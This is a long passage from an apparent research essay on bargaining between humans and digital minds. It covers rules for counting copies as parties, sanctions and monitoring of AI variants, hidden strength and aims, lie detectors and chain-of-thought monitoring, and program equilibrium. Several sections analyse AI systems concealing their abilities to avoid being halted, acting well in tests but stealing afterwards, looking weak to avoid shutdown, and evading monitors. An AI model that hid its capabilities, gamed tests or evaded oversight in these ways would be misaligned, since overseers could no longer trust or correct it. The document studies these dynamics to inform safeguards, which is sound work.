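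When an effort benefits everyone, such as securing shared networks against attack, a human or digital party could stay out of the agreement and still benefit from the others' cooperation. In Vohra and Ray's theory, two parties can always reach an efficient agreement, because if one leaves, nobody is left to cooperate without it. A digital side that split into two independent parties could therefore fail to reach an agreement that it would have reached as one.

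## Rules for counting copies as parties

If every digital mind counts as a separate party in a bargain, anyone who can afford hardware can buy bargaining power by running more copies. Suppose humans, bargaining as one party, would split resources equally with one digital mind, and the company that owns it wants to maximize the digital side's total share. Adding a copy that wants its own share raises that total from a half to two thirds. Each further copy adds less, but if a copy costs one ten-thousandth of the resources, the company gains by adding copies until there are 99 digital minds and humans get 1%.

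Giving each copy a vote or a seat in a bargain rewards whoever adds minds, though a seat gives more power because each party to a bargain can block it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, notes that an AI could save money by running its duplicates at a hundredth of normal speed, and asks whether each should get a hundredth of a vote. He also imagines a wealthy robot that makes a million duplicates in time to register for an election. An earlier post, *How robots and monsters might break* (2015), describes a being that splits into a million individuals, claims a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merges back into one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons make up an AI system that can split and merge like this.

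### Why an equal basic income runs out

Shulman and Bostrom's example of a basic income has the same weakness. Suppose a government can pay 100 million humans $20,000 a year each, and a human needs $10,000 to live. One million digital minds then qualify for equal payments, and each duplicates itself once a year, the most allowed under a limit that Schwitzgebel considers. After seven years there are 128 million digital minds, and the same budget pays each recipient about $8,800, less than a human needs to live.

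*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that a fair government does not have to pay everyone the same. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits, and few people object. The government could therefore pay humans $10,000 and give digital minds only what they need. If a digital mind costs 1/120 as much to support as a human, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration about energy, it needs about $83 a year. The money would then fall short in the fourteenth year instead of the seventh, so paying according to need only delays the problem.

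Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction. One option is to require anyone creating a new mind to first post a bond that covers its needs. At 5% interest, a bond of about $1,700 would pay a digital mind's $83 a year indefinitely.

### Which rules remove the incentive

A bond that small would not deter anyone who wanted more seats. The table compares six rules in a case where humans and one digital mind start with equal shares, and the digital mind then makes eight copies that each want their own share. All the parties value every unit equally.

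| Rule | Humans | Original digital mind | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat per mind | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fixed weights of one half for each group | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Creators share their weight with their copies | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Count at a date before the copying | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bond of half a unit per copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One seat per distinct set of interests | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

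As with copies that bring their own resources, a bond of less than half a unit each would leave humans with less than they had. The bond also has to go into the resources that the parties divide. With a bond of half a unit each, making eight copies then gains the digital side 4 units, the same amount it put up in bonds.

Fixed group weights protect humans, but digital minds can still gain at each other's expense by copying themselves. Suppose two unrelated digital minds each have a quarter of the resources. If one makes eight copies and the digital half is still split equally among digital minds, the other's share falls to a twentieth. Making creators share their weight with their copies prevents this too, because each family of copies keeps the weight of the mind it came from. A mind that splits and later merges has the same total weight throughout.

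A cut-off date works only if nobody has time to make copies between hearing about the date and reaching it. Waiting periods have a similar flaw. Schwitzgebel considers making new duplicates wait seven years to vote, as immigrants typically wait to apply for citizenship, but thinks this could still cause political chaos after a few election cycles.

Giving one seat to each distinct set of interests removes the incentive to make copies that all want the same factories. It does not help in the case shown in the table, because copies that each want their own share have opposing interests. Someone also has to work out which minds want the same thing. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal structure that could lead AIs to sort themselves by their goals. It is called an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The company holds money and compute, and an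 AI can act for it only with a digital certificate. AI managers risk losing these resources if they share control with an AI whose goals differ from theirs, so they have a reason to choose carefully. Companies whose managers choose badly tend to go bankrupt.

Arbel and colleagues designed A-corps to make AIs legally accountable, not to assign seats in a negotiation. If each A-corp had a seat, AIs with identical goals would have a reason to set up many of them.

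### Applying the rules to humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept a rule if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would probably restrict births. If people could duplicate themselves, societies would probably change their constitutions to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

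This test fits two principles that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Substrate non-discrimination means that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if one has a brain and the other runs on a computer. Ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same idea to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. The objections post points out that the first principle protects only conscious minds. A government that believed consciousness required biological neurons could deny digital minds any standing without violating it.

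Sharing weight among copies passes the test fairly well. Shulman and Bostrom cite it as a rule that humans might adopt for themselves, and a person who chose to duplicate herself would have little reason to complain that she had not gained a vote. A permanent cut-off date does much worse, since few people would accept a constitution that gave no say to anyone born after a certain year. One seat per distinct set of interests also fails, because a million voters who wanted the same policies would count as one.

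Fixed group weights are harder to judge. People sometimes accept them, as in the US Senate, where each state has two senators whatever its population. But if the groups were humans and digital minds, a woman and an exact emulation of her brain could have very different influence only because of what they were made of. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or deal with each other as two separate peoples. Fixed weights would suit the second arrangement better, though someone would still have to decide which group emulations of humans belonged to.

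### Copies that are not exact

There are many intermediate cases between an exact duplicate and a wholly new mind. Schwitzgebel imagines AI parents who blend their traits in an infant that matures slowly, and others who choose a ready-made adolescent from a library and adjust it. Human parents do not lose part of their vote when a child grows up, so a rule that makes copies share weight has to distinguish copies from children. If a small change were enough to make a copy count as a child, creators would make such changes to avoid sharing weight. The rule based on interests has the same weakness, since a company could make each copy want a slightly different kind of factory. Fixed group weights and bonds avoid this problem because they can treat every new digital mind alike.

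Copies also diverge over time. In Schwitzgebel's example, an AI called Shriya duplicates herself, and one Shriya works as a scientist while the other stays at home with their child. They become very different people, which makes it harder to justify giving them half a vote each. A government could increase the weight of each vote as the copies diverged, but patient creators would then gain voting power by making copies and waiting.

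Schwitzgebel suggests that people could avoid such puzzles by making AI reproduction about as slow and costly as human reproduction, although AIs might find this needlessly restrictive. Slow reproduction would not be enough if creators could still choose what each new mind would support. A company that planned decades ahead might pay for reliable allies even if each took eighteen years to mature.

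### The standing of minds that already exist

A copy does not choose to be made, yet several of these rules give it less influence than its original had. If creators share their weight with their copies, ten rounds of duplication leave each copy with 1/1,024 of a vote. Schwitzgebel argues that a duplicate without citizenship or a vote is not fully equal to the original. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a similar wrong done to Emma, an imagined AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma must live under laws and economic arrangements she cannot influence, and her developer does not let her form political views, in case they anger users.

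Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could be a person, in John Rawls's political sense, without being conscious. It would need the capacity to have a sense of justice and to form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They hold that such a being would have valid claims on society's institutions, and that nobody could dismiss those claims just because they complicated political theory or life.

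Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. They suggest that governments might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive to make them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject giving artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans, because the two would live so differently.

This reply gives a good reason to limit what creators gain, but a weaker one to limit what copies receive. A state that denied people the vote because their parents had broken a law on family size would be punishing the wrong people. Fining the creators would avoid this, but some would pay the fine and keep the extra seats, and others might belong to a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions against such a group may have to target its goals or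 the people who created it.

Sharing weight moves influence from the creator to the copy, which is fairer than leaving the copy with none. But the rule has to define the creator correctly. If a company duplicates a digital mind against its will, the copy's weight should come from the company, not from the original mind.

Another approach is to protect copies without giving them political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. *Personhood for digital minds is good* supports economic rights but sets voting rights aside, partly because no good defences exist yet against copied minds flooding an election. Economic and legal rights could prevent many abuses, but a mind that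 is not a party to a bargain cannot refuse its terms, which may include the rules that protect its property.

The number of minds without votes could also become very large. A commenter on *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a discussion about societies of brain emulations, argues that giving every copy a vote would force governments to severely restrict legal copying. Since rich people would want copies anyway, the commenter thinks one of the few possible outcomes is a huge majority of copies without votes.

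### Variants that concede less

Even if copies brought no extra seats, digital minds could still use extra resources to run more copies. Mohseni studies what happens when variants of an AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. One variant leaves 10% to humans and keeps 90%, while another keeps everything. If each round of copying multiplied each variant's population by the share it kept, the variant that kept everything could grow from 1% of the total population to more than half in 44 rounds.

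Sanctions can reverse this. Suppose monitors have a 0.5 chance of detecting a variant that concedes nothing, and detection costs it 0.3 of its resources. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it keeps 0.85 on average. This is less than the 0.9 that the conceding variant keeps, so the variant that concedes nothing dies out. In general, it spreads if

chance of detection × loss when detected < share that the other variant concedes

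With a loss of 0.3, the variant would spread if the chance of detection fell below a third. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including customers leaving or a developer retiring the variant.

More generous terms for humans require heavier sanctions. If the conceding variant left humans a third of the resources, as in the Nash solution to the running example, a loss of 0.3 would be too small to deter violations even if monitors caught every offender.

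AIs that care about humans cannot easily make up for those that do not. Resources that one AI gives to humans also satisfy the other AIs that care about humans, so each would rather let another give. In Mohseni's model, the most caring AIs give first and therefore grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than they were before AI, and possibly worse off.

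Monitoring is also less stable if the monitors come from the AI population. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.5 when every AI concedes a share to humans, and falls in proportion as variants that concede nothing replace the AIs that concede. Those variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population, but take over if they make up more. At 40%, the chance of detection is 0.3 and their expected loss is 0.09, less than the 0.1 they keep by conceding nothing.

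Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. Humans could do this, but they may find more capable AIs harder to catch. If the chance of detection fell to 0.2, monitors would have to take more than half of an offender's resources to stop it from spreading.

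## Hidden strength, aims and welfare

In most of the bargains so far, both sides know what agreement or failure would bring. In practice, humans may not know how well the digital side could fight, how little it would accept, what it wants, or how much it would benefit from an extra processor. The digital side may be just as unsure about humans. Each of these facts can affect the division, so each side can gain by misreporting the facts about itself.

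The table shows the effect some false claims would have in the running example if the other side believed them. In that example, the human payoff is √x and the digital payoff is 1 − x.

| False claim | Rule | Human share if both are honest | Human share after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital side claims a fallback of 0.5 instead of 0 | Nash | 33% | 17% |
| Humans claim that their returns do not diminish | Nash | 33% | 50% |
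| Digital side claims to benefit a tenth as much from each unit | Egalitarian | 38% | 1% |
| Digital side claims to benefit ten times as much from each unit | Utilitarian | 25% | 0.25% |

A party can also lie about its goals. A digital side that has no use for farmland could pretend to want it, then give up its claim in return for more electricity.

Negotiators may lie to seem stronger or weaker than they are. Fearon points out that states exaggerate their strength to win concessions and hide it to keep a surprise attack possible or to avoid looking like the aggressor. A digital mind might want to look strong while bargaining over electricity and weak while people decide whether to switch it off.

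### When both sides expect to win

Suppose humans put their chance of winning a conflict over resources at 0.6, the digital side puts its chance at 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the resources by fighting, whoever wins. Humans will accept no less than 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the resources, and the digital side no less than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both sides. In general, a peaceful division exists only if the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by no more than the combined losses from fighting. Here the sum exceeds 1 by 0.3, but the combined losses are only 0.2.

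Rational parties disagree like this only when they have different information, so they could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know. If both then put the digital side's chance of winning at 0.55, both would prefer any human share between 0.35 and 0.55 to war. Fearon therefore asks what stops them from sharing their information.

His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. A digital side that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would be in the same position, because proving the flaw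 existed would let humans repair it.

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both know that the digital side has a 0.7 chance of winning and would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. Only humans know whether their own losses from fighting would be 0.05 or 0.25, and the digital side thinks these equally likely. If it offers humans 0.25, they accept in either case and it keeps 0.75. If it offers 0.05, humans accept only if their losses would be 0.25. The digital side then has an even chance of keeping 0.95 or fighting a war worth 0.6 to it, for an average of 0.775. It therefore does better on average with the low offer, even though this brings a 50% risk of war.

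Asking humans about their costs would not help, since they would claim that their costs were low whether or not this was true. Fearon shows that, in a model of this kind, an announcement that has no consequences for whoever makes it leaves the risk of war unchanged. An informative signal has to be one that a weaker party would not want to send, such as mobilizing troops, but such signals can themselves make war more likely.

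### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better procedure might seem able to solve the problem, for example by having both sides report in confidence to a neutral official. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there are limits to what any procedure can do. In their theorem, a seller owns one indivisible object and a buyer may want it. They assume that:

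- each party knows what the object is worth to it, but knows only the odds of the other's possible values;
- the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range;
- the ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade would be worthwhile;
- neither party minds risk, and each simply adds the value of money to the value of the object;
- each party can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part;
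- no outsider contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem covers every form of haggling because of a result called the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, an official could instead ask the parties for their values and make the moves they would have made. If a party could do better by lying to the official, it could also have done better by playing differently in the original game.

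Suppose a digital side owns a data centre that humans might buy, and its value to each side is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller with value v asks for ⅔v + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. If the data centre is worth 0.4 to the digital side and 0.6 to humans, the digital side asks for about 0.52 and humans offer about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a price of 0.5 would have benefited both.

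The two sides trade only when their values differ by at least a quarter, so they miss about 44% of worthwhile trades. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still achieve about 84% of the possible gains. No other procedure that meets the conditions achieves more. Making every worthwhile trade happen would take an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from those trades. The subsidy is needed because, to give both parties a reason to be honest, the procedure has to reward each of them with the whole gain from trade, which the trade produces only once.

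A designer who asks both sides for their payoffs and computes a division from the answers faces the same limits. Under the theorem's assumptions, the procedure must give someone a reason to lie, miss some deals that would benefit both sides, force someone to take part at a loss, or rely on outside money. The problem disappears if the two sides' ranges of possible values do not overlap. If everyone knows that the data centre is worth more than 0.5 to humans and less than 0.5 to the digital side, a fixed price of 0.5 always works without anyone having to report their payoffs.

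### Doubt about costs and doubt about strength

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the parties do not know whether they can gain from a deal, whereas two sides facing a costly war know that they can gain from peace. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) adapt the approach to war and find that the outcome depends on what the parties are unsure about.

If the two sides are unsure only about each other's costs, some procedures always prevent war, but the terms cannot depend on what either side reports. In the earlier example, a rule could give humans 0.3 and the digital side 0.7, matching their chances of victory, and neither side would fight, whatever its costs. The risk of war arose because the digital side could make a final offer and hope for more.

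Doubt about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose the digital side's chance of winning is either 0.9 or 0.5, and only the digital side knows which. Each side loses 0.05 from fighting, whoever wins. A strong digital side will accept no less than 0.85. A weak one would claim to be strong if that brought a larger share, so a procedure that always avoids war must give both types the same amount, leaving humans at most 0.15. But if humans think the two types equally likely, they expect 0.25 from fighting and will refuse. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the losses from war are small enough, doubt about strength creates some risk of war under every procedure in which either side can reject a settlement. In the example, an outsider could prevent war by adding resources worth 0.1 to the total.

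### A Nash solution for unknown types

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's theory to parties who do not know exactly whom they are facing. They treat each party as a set of possible types. A digital side, for example, could have one type with a good fallback and another with a poor one. Their solution maximizes the product of all the types' gains, each raised to the power of that type's probability.

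According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Harsanyi and Selten adapted Nash's axioms and added two. One requires that the agreement stay the same if a type is split into two identical types whose probabilities add up to the original's. Imagining two versions of a digital mind therefore does not strengthen its position, though making a second copy can. The other axiom requires that if two sets of probabilities lead to the same agreement, any mixture of them does too.

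Suppose both sides value every unit equally and humans have a fallback of zero. The digital side is either weak, with a fallback of zero, or strong, with a fallback of 0.5. If humans knew which, the Nash solution would give them half of the resources against a weak digital side and a quarter against a strong one. If the two types are equally likely, the product is

human gain × (weak type's gain)^0.5 × (strong type's gain)^0.5

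Among arrangements in which neither type gains by lying, the one with the largest product gives humans about 30%, whichever type they face.

If only one digital side in ten is strong, the best arrangement gives about 51% of the resources to a digital side that admits to being weak. One that claims to be strong gets 90% if the talks succeed, but they have a 44% chance of collapsing. A weak digital side gains nothing by lying, because a 56% chance of getting 90% is also worth about 51% to it. A strong one can accept the risk because it has a good fallback. This arrangement loses some worthwhile agreements, but without the risk of collapse, weak digital sides would claim to be strong.

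This method requires the parties to agree on how likely each type is, and nobody has a record of past digital minds to estimate those odds from. The axioms are also open to dispute. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalized the Nash solution differently, using three other axioms.

### Why humans and AI might misjudge each other

Goldstein argues that information failures are unusually likely between AI and humanity. A score on a multiple-choice test is a poor predictor of whether an AI system would win a conflict. The two sides might fight over control of the internet, where neither has much experience, and biological weapons might not affect AI systems. Because AI systems learn their strategies in training, developers have limited insight into how these systems would pursue a goal, and the systems can behave unexpectedly outside test conditions.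 They may also make decisions too fast for humans to predict the effect on a war.

Goldstein acknowledges that these difficulties do not by themselves cause war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and humans may analyse evidence differently, and bluffing may work better when nobody has a reliable estimate to check it against. Humans may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so treat victory as certain. If the cost of fighting is 0.1, such humans would demand at least 0.9, and the digital side would prefer war if it thought its chance of winning was above 0.2.

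This kind of overconfidence is not a rational response to private information, so more honest talks might not correct it. But it might be easier to correct than ignorance of a real secret, because humans could learn from evidence they already have.

### Why a capable AI might hide its ability

Humans who fear a highly capable AI might make it a rule to halt any system that shows high ability. Mohseni proves that such a rule can lead all highly capable systems to hide their ability, including aligned ones, meaning those that care about humans.

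In Mohseni's model, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. A capable AI can show its ability or accept a penalty to hide it. Testers detect hiding with some probability, and humans then decide whether to halt the AI. Capable AIs are dangerous enough on average that humans would halt any system they knew to be capable, but rare enough that humans let systems that look weak continue.

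Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 points to an AI, being halted is worth 0, and hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 1 point. Testers halt any AI whose ability they discover, and they catch 30% of those that hide. An AI that shows its ability gets 0, while one that hides it gets 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average. An aligned AI has the same reason to hide, and another if it expects its work to help people.

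If 40% of capable systems are misaligned, 40% of those that testers catch hiding their capabilities will be misaligned. Catching an AI hiding its capabilities therefore shows that it is capable but gives no evidence about its aims. If 20% of all systems are capable, about 15% of those that appear weak are capable systems that testers missed.

This result assumes that the drawbacks of hiding strength are small enough for both kinds of AI to do it. If developers trained aligned systems to prefer being halted to deceiving people, concealment would again be evidence of bad aims. Mohseni cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on tests of ability, but this research does not establish how often they would choose to.

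### Measurement, audits and payment

Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, and wargames that involve AI. Better tests would also discourage concealment, but in the example above, concealment would remain worthwhile unless the tests caught more than 90% of cases.

Mohseni recommends that humans consider an AI's aims as well as its capability when deciding whether to halt it. If humans let capable systems continue when there was good evidence that those systems were aligned, an aligned system would have less to lose by showing what it could do. This only works if people can test a system's aims, and a misaligned system has a strong reason to fake good ones.

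An outside auditor could examine both sides' secrets and publish only an estimate of the odds. Japan could have shown its plans to such an auditor without showing them to Russia. The auditor would have to check the facts independently, because Fey and Ramsay's results also apply to talks run by a mediator who knows only what the parties report. Both sides would also have to trust the auditor not to favour its own kind or leak what it learned.

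Humans could also pay AI systems to disclose their abilities. In the example, a capable AI that did not care about humans would need at least 6 points to reveal its ability and accept being halted. If testers caught concealment 80% of the time, hiding would be worth only 1 point on average, so a payment of 1 point would be enough. Payment and testing therefore work better together than either does alone.

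### Claims about welfare

Although an AI can hide a skill, it cannot easily fake one. An AI that is unable to break into a secure network will fail a fair test of that skill even if it tries to pass, so passing proves at least that much ability. A claim to be suffering has no comparable test. A digital mind could make the claim just as easily whether or not it was suffering, and if such reports brought more resources, it would have a reason to make them either way. Fearon's argument about announcements that take no effort or sacrifice also applies here.

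Choices that require a sacrifice are more informative. If a digital mind gives up ten hours of computing time to avoid a task, it probably prefers not to do the task. But the choice does not show whether the mind feels anything, or how any distress compares with a human's. Ten hours is also a small sacrifice for a mind that owns a million, and a mind that owns none cannot make it at all.

The people who control a digital mind may have an incentive to hide its suffering. A company that would owe compensation to a suffering mind could train it to say that it was content, or to accept unpleasant tasks without objecting. Its reports and choices would then be unreliable evidence of its welfare. An auditor could look for signs of such training in the company's records, but finding them would show only that the mind's reports were unreliable, not how it fared.

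A bargaining rule can remove some of the incentive to lie about welfare. The Nash solution is scale-invariant, so a digital side gains nothing by claiming that every unit of resources does it ten times as much good. It could still gain by lying about its fallback or about how quickly its returns diminish.

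## When one side can read the other's mind

A negotiator who could read the other side's mind would not have to rely on its claims. Humans who control a digital mind's hardware can inspect its workings, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or try out offers on a copy. A digital mind might predict people from what they have said and done. Accurate reading prevents failed talks, but it can also leave the side being read with no gain from the deal.

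Suppose humans make a digital side one final offer for dividing one unit of resources. The digital side's reservation value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If humans cannot read it, an offer of y succeeds with probability y, so they gain y × (1 − y) on average. Their best offer is 0.5, which fails half the time. On average, humans then gain 0.25 and the digital side gains 0.125 over its reservation value.

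Humans who can read the digital side's reservation value offer exactly that amount. Every negotiation succeeds, humans gain 0.5 on average, and the digital side gains nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the same problem for an employee or contractor, where someone who learns the least the other party will accept can set terms that leave that party no better off than walking away.

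The digital side loses its gain only because humans can also make a final offer. If the two sides instead split the surplus equally once humans knew the reservation value, each would gain 0.25 on average, twice what the digital side gains when nobody can read it.

### How well humans can read digital minds

Humans cannot yet read digital minds this accurately. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors. One was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. Another used the probabilities that the tested model gave to possible answers, and two were probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activity inside the network. Each detector's score is the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%.

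When a prompt led models to lie, the probes and the probability-based detector had median scores of 81% to 85%. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One translated sentences into French as if the user were a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. On these models, the same three detectors fell to between 50% and 65%. The detector that read the reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words.

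Written reasoning reveals more than final answers do, but it is incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the final answer did not. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that monitoring written reasoning works only while models need to write it out to solve complex problems. A model that reasoned entirely in internal states would leave no text to read.

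Some humans can also see more of a digital mind's reasoning than others. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic lets customers see raw reasoning, while OpenAI gives them only summaries. A government that bargained with a digital mind might therefore know less about it than the company that built it does.

An unreliable detector can cause talks to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose the digital side's reservation value is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. Without a detector, humans do best by offering 0.4, which the digital side always accepts. With a detector, they offer almost nothing whenever it indicates a reservation value of 0, and the digital side rejects that offer if its value is actually 0.4. The table assumes that the detector is equally accurate in both cases.

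| Detector's accuracy | Average human gain | Average digital gain | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 65% | 0.63 | 0.07 | 17.5% |
| 82% | 0.71 | 0.04 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |

The best probe on the trained models scored 65%. At that level, humans gain 0.025 by using the detector and the digital side loses 0.13.

### Rehearsing on copies

Humans who can run a digital mind can learn what it will accept without understanding its internals. They can make an offer to a copy, see whether it accepts, then reset it and try a different offer. If the copy accepts any offer above its reservation value and cannot tell a rehearsal from the real talks, seven rehearsals are enough to find that value to within a hundredth of the total at stake.

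Even a few rehearsals shift the gains toward humans. In the example with one final offer, humans with one rehearsal do best by testing an offer of 1/3 on the copy. If the copy accepts, they offer 1/3 in the real talks, and otherwise they offer 2/3. With this strategy, humans gain 0.33 on average and the digital side gains 0.11, and a third of the talks fail. With three rehearsals, humans gain 0.44 and the digital side only 0.05.

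Rehearsals could also show humans how to talk a digital mind into accepting less. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could identify psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could then exploit in every other copy.

But rehearsal can help both sides if the main obstacle to a deal is a lack of trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company share a profit of $50,000. But the company could instruct the AI to steal all $150,000, so Alice declines.

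Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to test the AI first. In one equilibrium, the company plans to steal 7% of the time, and Alice tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If a test cost only $1,000, she would test just as often, but the company would plan to steal only 1% of the time. In another equilibrium, Alice still walks away.

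A digital mind that expects rehearsals can exploit them. Kovařík and colleagues show that when simulation is free or subsidized, the simulated side can in effect move first, because the other side sees its choice and responds. A digital mind with a reservation value of 0.2 might therefore adopt a policy of refusing anything below 0.9. Every copy would follow the policy, and humans who believed the rehearsals would do best to offer 0.9. In some games, the side that can simulate would be better off without that ability.

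Clifton (2020) similarly points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that, in the game of Chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it happen. Humans could respond to a policy of refusing low offers by retraining the digital mind or by promising not to rehearse. Rehearsal therefore lets humans take the digital side's gain only if the digital side cannot commit to such a policy.

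The results for Alice also require that the AI cannot tell when it is in a test, or cannot act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could behave well in the test and steal afterwards.

### How well digital minds can read humans

A digital side cannot copy a human negotiator or restart a conversation with the person's memory of it erased, so it would have to learn from records of that person and of other people. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that builds a detailed and accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from public behaviour, and point out that it could violate the person's privacy merely by thinking. They also suggest that people might deal with very persuasive AIs only through "guardian AIs" that work for them.

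The evidence for this ability is weaker than the evidence on reading models. In the Osaka bargaining experiment, GPT-5.4 made almost everyone the same opening offer, so it did not adjust that offer to each person. But the researchers did not ask it to predict what anyone would accept.

Governments may be easier to read than individuals, because they often debate their aims and limits in public. If the digital side made the final offer in the earlier example and could read humans perfectly, the average human gain would fall from 0.125 to zero. People who reject offers they find unfair would have some protection. If the digital side correctly predicted that a town would refuse anything below 0.4, it would have to offer 0.4 to get a deal, even if the town would get nothing without one.

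### Programs that read each other

Being readable can help both sides if each can base its behaviour on what it reads. Koons's arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side would get 3 if neither armed, but a side that arms alone gets 4, so both arm and get 2 each.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each side instead submits a program that can read the other's code. His solution, which Clifton sets out, is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both sides submit this program, neither arms and each gets 3. A side that submits any other program faces an armed opponent and gets at most 2, so neither side has a reason to switch. This is called a program equilibrium.

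Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile, since one extra space could set off the arms race. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a more flexible program by Caspar Oesterheld. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches an unconditional choice to cooperate, so both cooperate. If that probability is 1%, an opponent that always arms gets 2.02 on average, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

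*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if they can search through sufficiently long proofs.

Program equilibrium does not determine how to divide the gains, so the two sides would still need a bargaining rule. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. At the power station, with no threats and fallbacks of 4 units for the town and 2 for the digital minds, programs could sustain a split of 10 for the town and 2 for the digital minds, or 4 for the town and 8 for the digital minds.

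Humans have no source code to show, but Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions as programs if the other side can inspect them. A digital mind that read a law would still have to trust officials to follow it. Humans would face a similar problem, because the code a digital mind shows them might not be what controls its actions. Revealing source code may also be impractical, according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025). Even readable programs can mislead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code, and some of their strategies were deceptive.

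### Conditional disclosure

A digital side may want to prove its strength without losing it, as with the software flaw that humans could repair once they saw it. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack, so the country keeps them out. If its rival thinks it is probably weak, the rival makes a low offer, and the country goes to war if it is actually strong.

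DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side commit to a device that reads the other's device. Each device reveals its owner's secrets only if the other device will do the same and carry out the agreed division. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that such devices can sustain any efficient outcome that each side expects to be at least as good as being punished. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not prevent this, because the devices verify secrets instead of relying on what each side reports.

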